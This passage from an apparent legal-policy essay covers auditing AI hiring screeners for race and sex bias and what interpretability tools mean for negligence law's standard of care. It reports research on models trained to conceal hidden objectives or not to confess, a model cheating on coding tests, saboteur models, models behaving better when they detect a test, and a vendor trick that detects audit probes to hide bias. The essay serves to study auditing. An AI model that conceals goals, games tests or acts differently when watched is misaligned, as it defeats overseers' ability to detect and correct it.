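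A vendor could also make an explanation look innocent. It could replace distance with four factors that closely track it, such as postcode and commuting time, each lowering the applicant's score by 5 points. Job history, at 6 points, would then top the list, although location still took 20 points off her score. Many attribution methods work by scoring artificial applications, some of them absurd, such as one from a school leaver with 20 years' experience. In a more elaborate trick, a vendor could build a model that detects these applications and scores them without using location. Neither trick changes who gets an interview, so comparing interview rates by race would still expose the bias.

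### Race inside a language model

Some screeners now run on large language models, which have no short formula to examine. A language model processes an application by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces an answer. Karvonen and Marks (2025) show how an auditor can use these activations in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*.

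They gave several models the same CVs under names that suggested different races and sexes, and asked whom to interview. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. Differences in interview rates were minimal with a bare prompt, but reached up to 12% when the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%. The models favoured Black and female candidates, the opposite of what the employer's screener did, but Title VII protects white and male applicants too. Removing names did not solve the problem, because models also reacted to membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college.

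To find where the study's four open models represented race, Karvonen and Marks averaged each model's activations separately for texts about Black people and texts about white people, then subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a direction in the model's space of activations, and they found one for sex the same way. Then, while a model read real CVs, they moved every activation to the midpoint along both directions. The gaps usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%. The method also worked for the college affiliations, even though the direction came from separate texts. This suggests that the models had been inferring race from the college.

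An auditor can use this method only if she already suspects that race plays a part, but a sparse autoencoder can reveal things she did not think to look for. Researchers need it because each number in an activation takes part in many concepts at once, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to copy activations using a much longer list of features, only a few of which can be active at a time. This restriction tends to make each feature stand for one recognisable thing. Researchers label each feature by looking at which passages of text activate it.

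### The hidden-objectives experiment

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective that a model had learned to conceal.

AI companies often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic's researchers gave a model a hidden objective based on this practice. They first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases while concealing this. The objective was to do whatever the model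 expected a reward model to score highly, even where this could harm users, for example by not advising them to see a doctor.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted, and three found it. One technique from the experiment was to have the model write the user's next message, because it had learned to conceal things mainly in its own replies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that success in earlier work on this model depended crucially on access to its training data, which contained the invented documents. An employer that buys a screener will rarely have access to its training data.

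Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. An agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first guess, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The autoencoder may therefore have worked partly as a complicated way to search for incriminating data.

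Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to avoid this with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary English. It consists of two adapted copies of the model being studied. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the original. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors who used this tool found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing any training data. Without the autoencoder, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

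The descriptions can be false. One referred to a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by having another model score true descriptions against false ones. The true description scored higher in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. When the false description was a fluent version with one to four claims changed, the true one scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training rewards a description for identifying the right activation, which it can do even with a detail wrong. A description of the screener could concern the right applicant and still give the wrong reason for her rejection.

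In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) have since reduced the number of false claims. They also found that long training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

### How often auditors find the problem

A single planted objective is a narrow test, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours. Some models always flattered the user, and others subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

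| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that writes many passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a change to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked through prompts and did not need the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but made a difference in particular cases. With one model hostile to AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16. The honesty adjustment did harm because models produced false confessions of faults, and the agent wasted effort on them.

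The agent sometimes failed to use evidence it had. In one case, features pointed to the format of programming competitions, which was directly relevant because the model cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Chan found that people avoid explanations they may not like, but these agents missed what the explanations showed even though they had no such motive.

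The average success rate across all the tools also depended on how the researchers had trained the models, ranging from 51.3% for the easiest type of model to 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which type a faulty commercial screener would resemble.

Auditors do best when a model's behavior openly shows what it pursues. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an automated agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and raised no false alarm about two harmless ones. But the sample was tiny, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in medical models and found a strong correlation (0.79) between how often a model voiced its bias and how well an auditor could find it without tools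 for inspecting the model's internals.

A screener's bias probably would not have been planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours that arose on their own. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two misleading labels in the code, it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. They then tested whether other AI systems could predict the effects of such edits, and whether tools that read activations improved the predictions. None of the three tools they tested, which included sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, did.

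Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to find because they leave traces unrelated to the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt itself, so it does not stand out. The tools' outputs often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but those of the natural language autoencoder explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference.

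### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and an employer might take this as an explanation of who gets an interview. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of models whose decisions showed a clear race or gender gap and found no mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 CVs for which one model changed its decision when only the apparent race or sex changed, and again the reasoning mentioned neither. Writing out reasons can still affect the decision. In one setting it removed the bias, but the bias returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10%.

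A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than usual. In 2026, Anthropic's natural language autoencoder found signs of this recognition in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, although the model's output never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations. The tool can make mistakes, so these figures could be too low or too high. In a test that gave a model the chance to blackmail an engineer, the model's output revealed suspicion of a test more often than the tool did.

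Written reasoning may also become less informative as developers change how they train their models. It is still worth reading, because a line such as "this applicant may take parental leave" gives the employer a good reason to investigate. But the employer can't treat neutral reasons as evidence that the screener is fair.

### Whether better tools raise the standard of care

Negligence law holds a firm to the same duty of care whatever tools exist, but what that duty requires depends partly on those tools. In the earlier example, a hospital could spend $20,000 on a test that was certain to find a fault and so prevent $100,000 of expected harm. If the test finds only 14% of faults, close to the best rate in Anthropic's experiment without training data, it prevents $14,000 of expected harm, and a reasonable hospital could skip it. If it finds 90%, it prevents $90,000, and skipping it is careless.

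This argument works only if someone has measured the tool's error rates on systems like the one in question. Success at finding planted objectives is not enough, since Karvonen and colleagues found that the same kinds of tools did not help with natural behaviours. A tool can also raise many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 screeners have a hidden bias, and a tool flags 90% of these and 10% of the others. It flags 140 screeners, of which only 45 are biased. An employer whose screener is flagged should therefore investigate further before concluding that the screener discriminates.

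The firm must also be able to use the tool. Perrier's score for what a company knows falls as the cost of finding out rises, so the same tool could count heavily against a developer that holds the model and hardly at all against an employer that cannot get access to it. An employer should be held responsible for not running a test only if it could have run the test itself or paid someone else a reasonable price to run it.

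Finally, the firm must be able to act on the result. Learning that a language model represents applicants' race is of little use by itself, because a model may do that with any application that contains a name. It is much more useful to learn that interview decisions change when someone neutralises that representation. A developer could then adjust the activations, as Karvonen and Marks did, and an employer could stop using the screener or demand a repair.

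The argument against setting a legal standard now is that immature tools offer false assurance. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 screeners have a hidden bias, and a tool finds 14% of them and raises no false alarms. It catches 7 and passes the other 993, of which 43 are biased. A screener that passes still has a 4.3% chance of being biased, compared with 5% before the test. If courts accepted a pass as proof of reasonable care, a vendor could protect itself with a test that gave almost no evidence that its screener was unbiased. Barez and colleagues list false confidence among the risks of interpretability, and they say the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

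This is a strong objection to giving firms credit for a clean result, but a much weaker reason to ignore a bad one. A bad result, even from an unreliable tool, can give a developer reason to run a cheaper and more dependable check. A developer that ignored such a warning could not excuse itself by saying that the tool is often wrong. A court could therefore take a bad result seriously while giving a clean one little weight, at least until someone has measured how often the tool misses a fault.

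### A screener the employer cannot open

Suppose the vendor built the employer's screener on a commercial language model rented from an AI developer. The employer sends in applications and gets scores back. Neither the employer nor the vendor can read the model's activations, so only the developer could meet a standard that required internal inspection. But the developer may know nothing about the employer's jobs or applicants.

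On the evidence so far, the employer loses little by this. It can compare interview rates by race, and it can investigate individual decisions by editing applications. For example, it could change only "Howard University", a historically Black institution, to "Georgetown University" and submit each version 30 times. If the results differ, it has good evidence that the college affects the decision. Each of Karvonen and colleagues' investigations used 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about $1 to $2. At $2 each, investigating 500 decisions would cost $1,000. The argument about the standard of care can be made for tests this cheap before interpretability improves.

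The immaturity of inspection tools does excuse the employer in one case, when the screener has a trigger that nobody would think to try and ordinary tests find nothing wrong. Internal inspection might have revealed the trigger, but no available tool does so reliably, so the employer is not careless for missing it.

That protection would shrink if the tools improved. Once a dependable internal test existed and some vendors allowed it, an employer that chose a vendor forbidding it would have helped cause its own ignorance, much as John did when he threw away the operating booklet. Even now, an employer can ask for a contract that lets it submit test applications and requires the vendor to pass on any findings about race or sex, including the developer's. An employer would have trouble explaining why it turned down such a clause if the vendor offered it for free.
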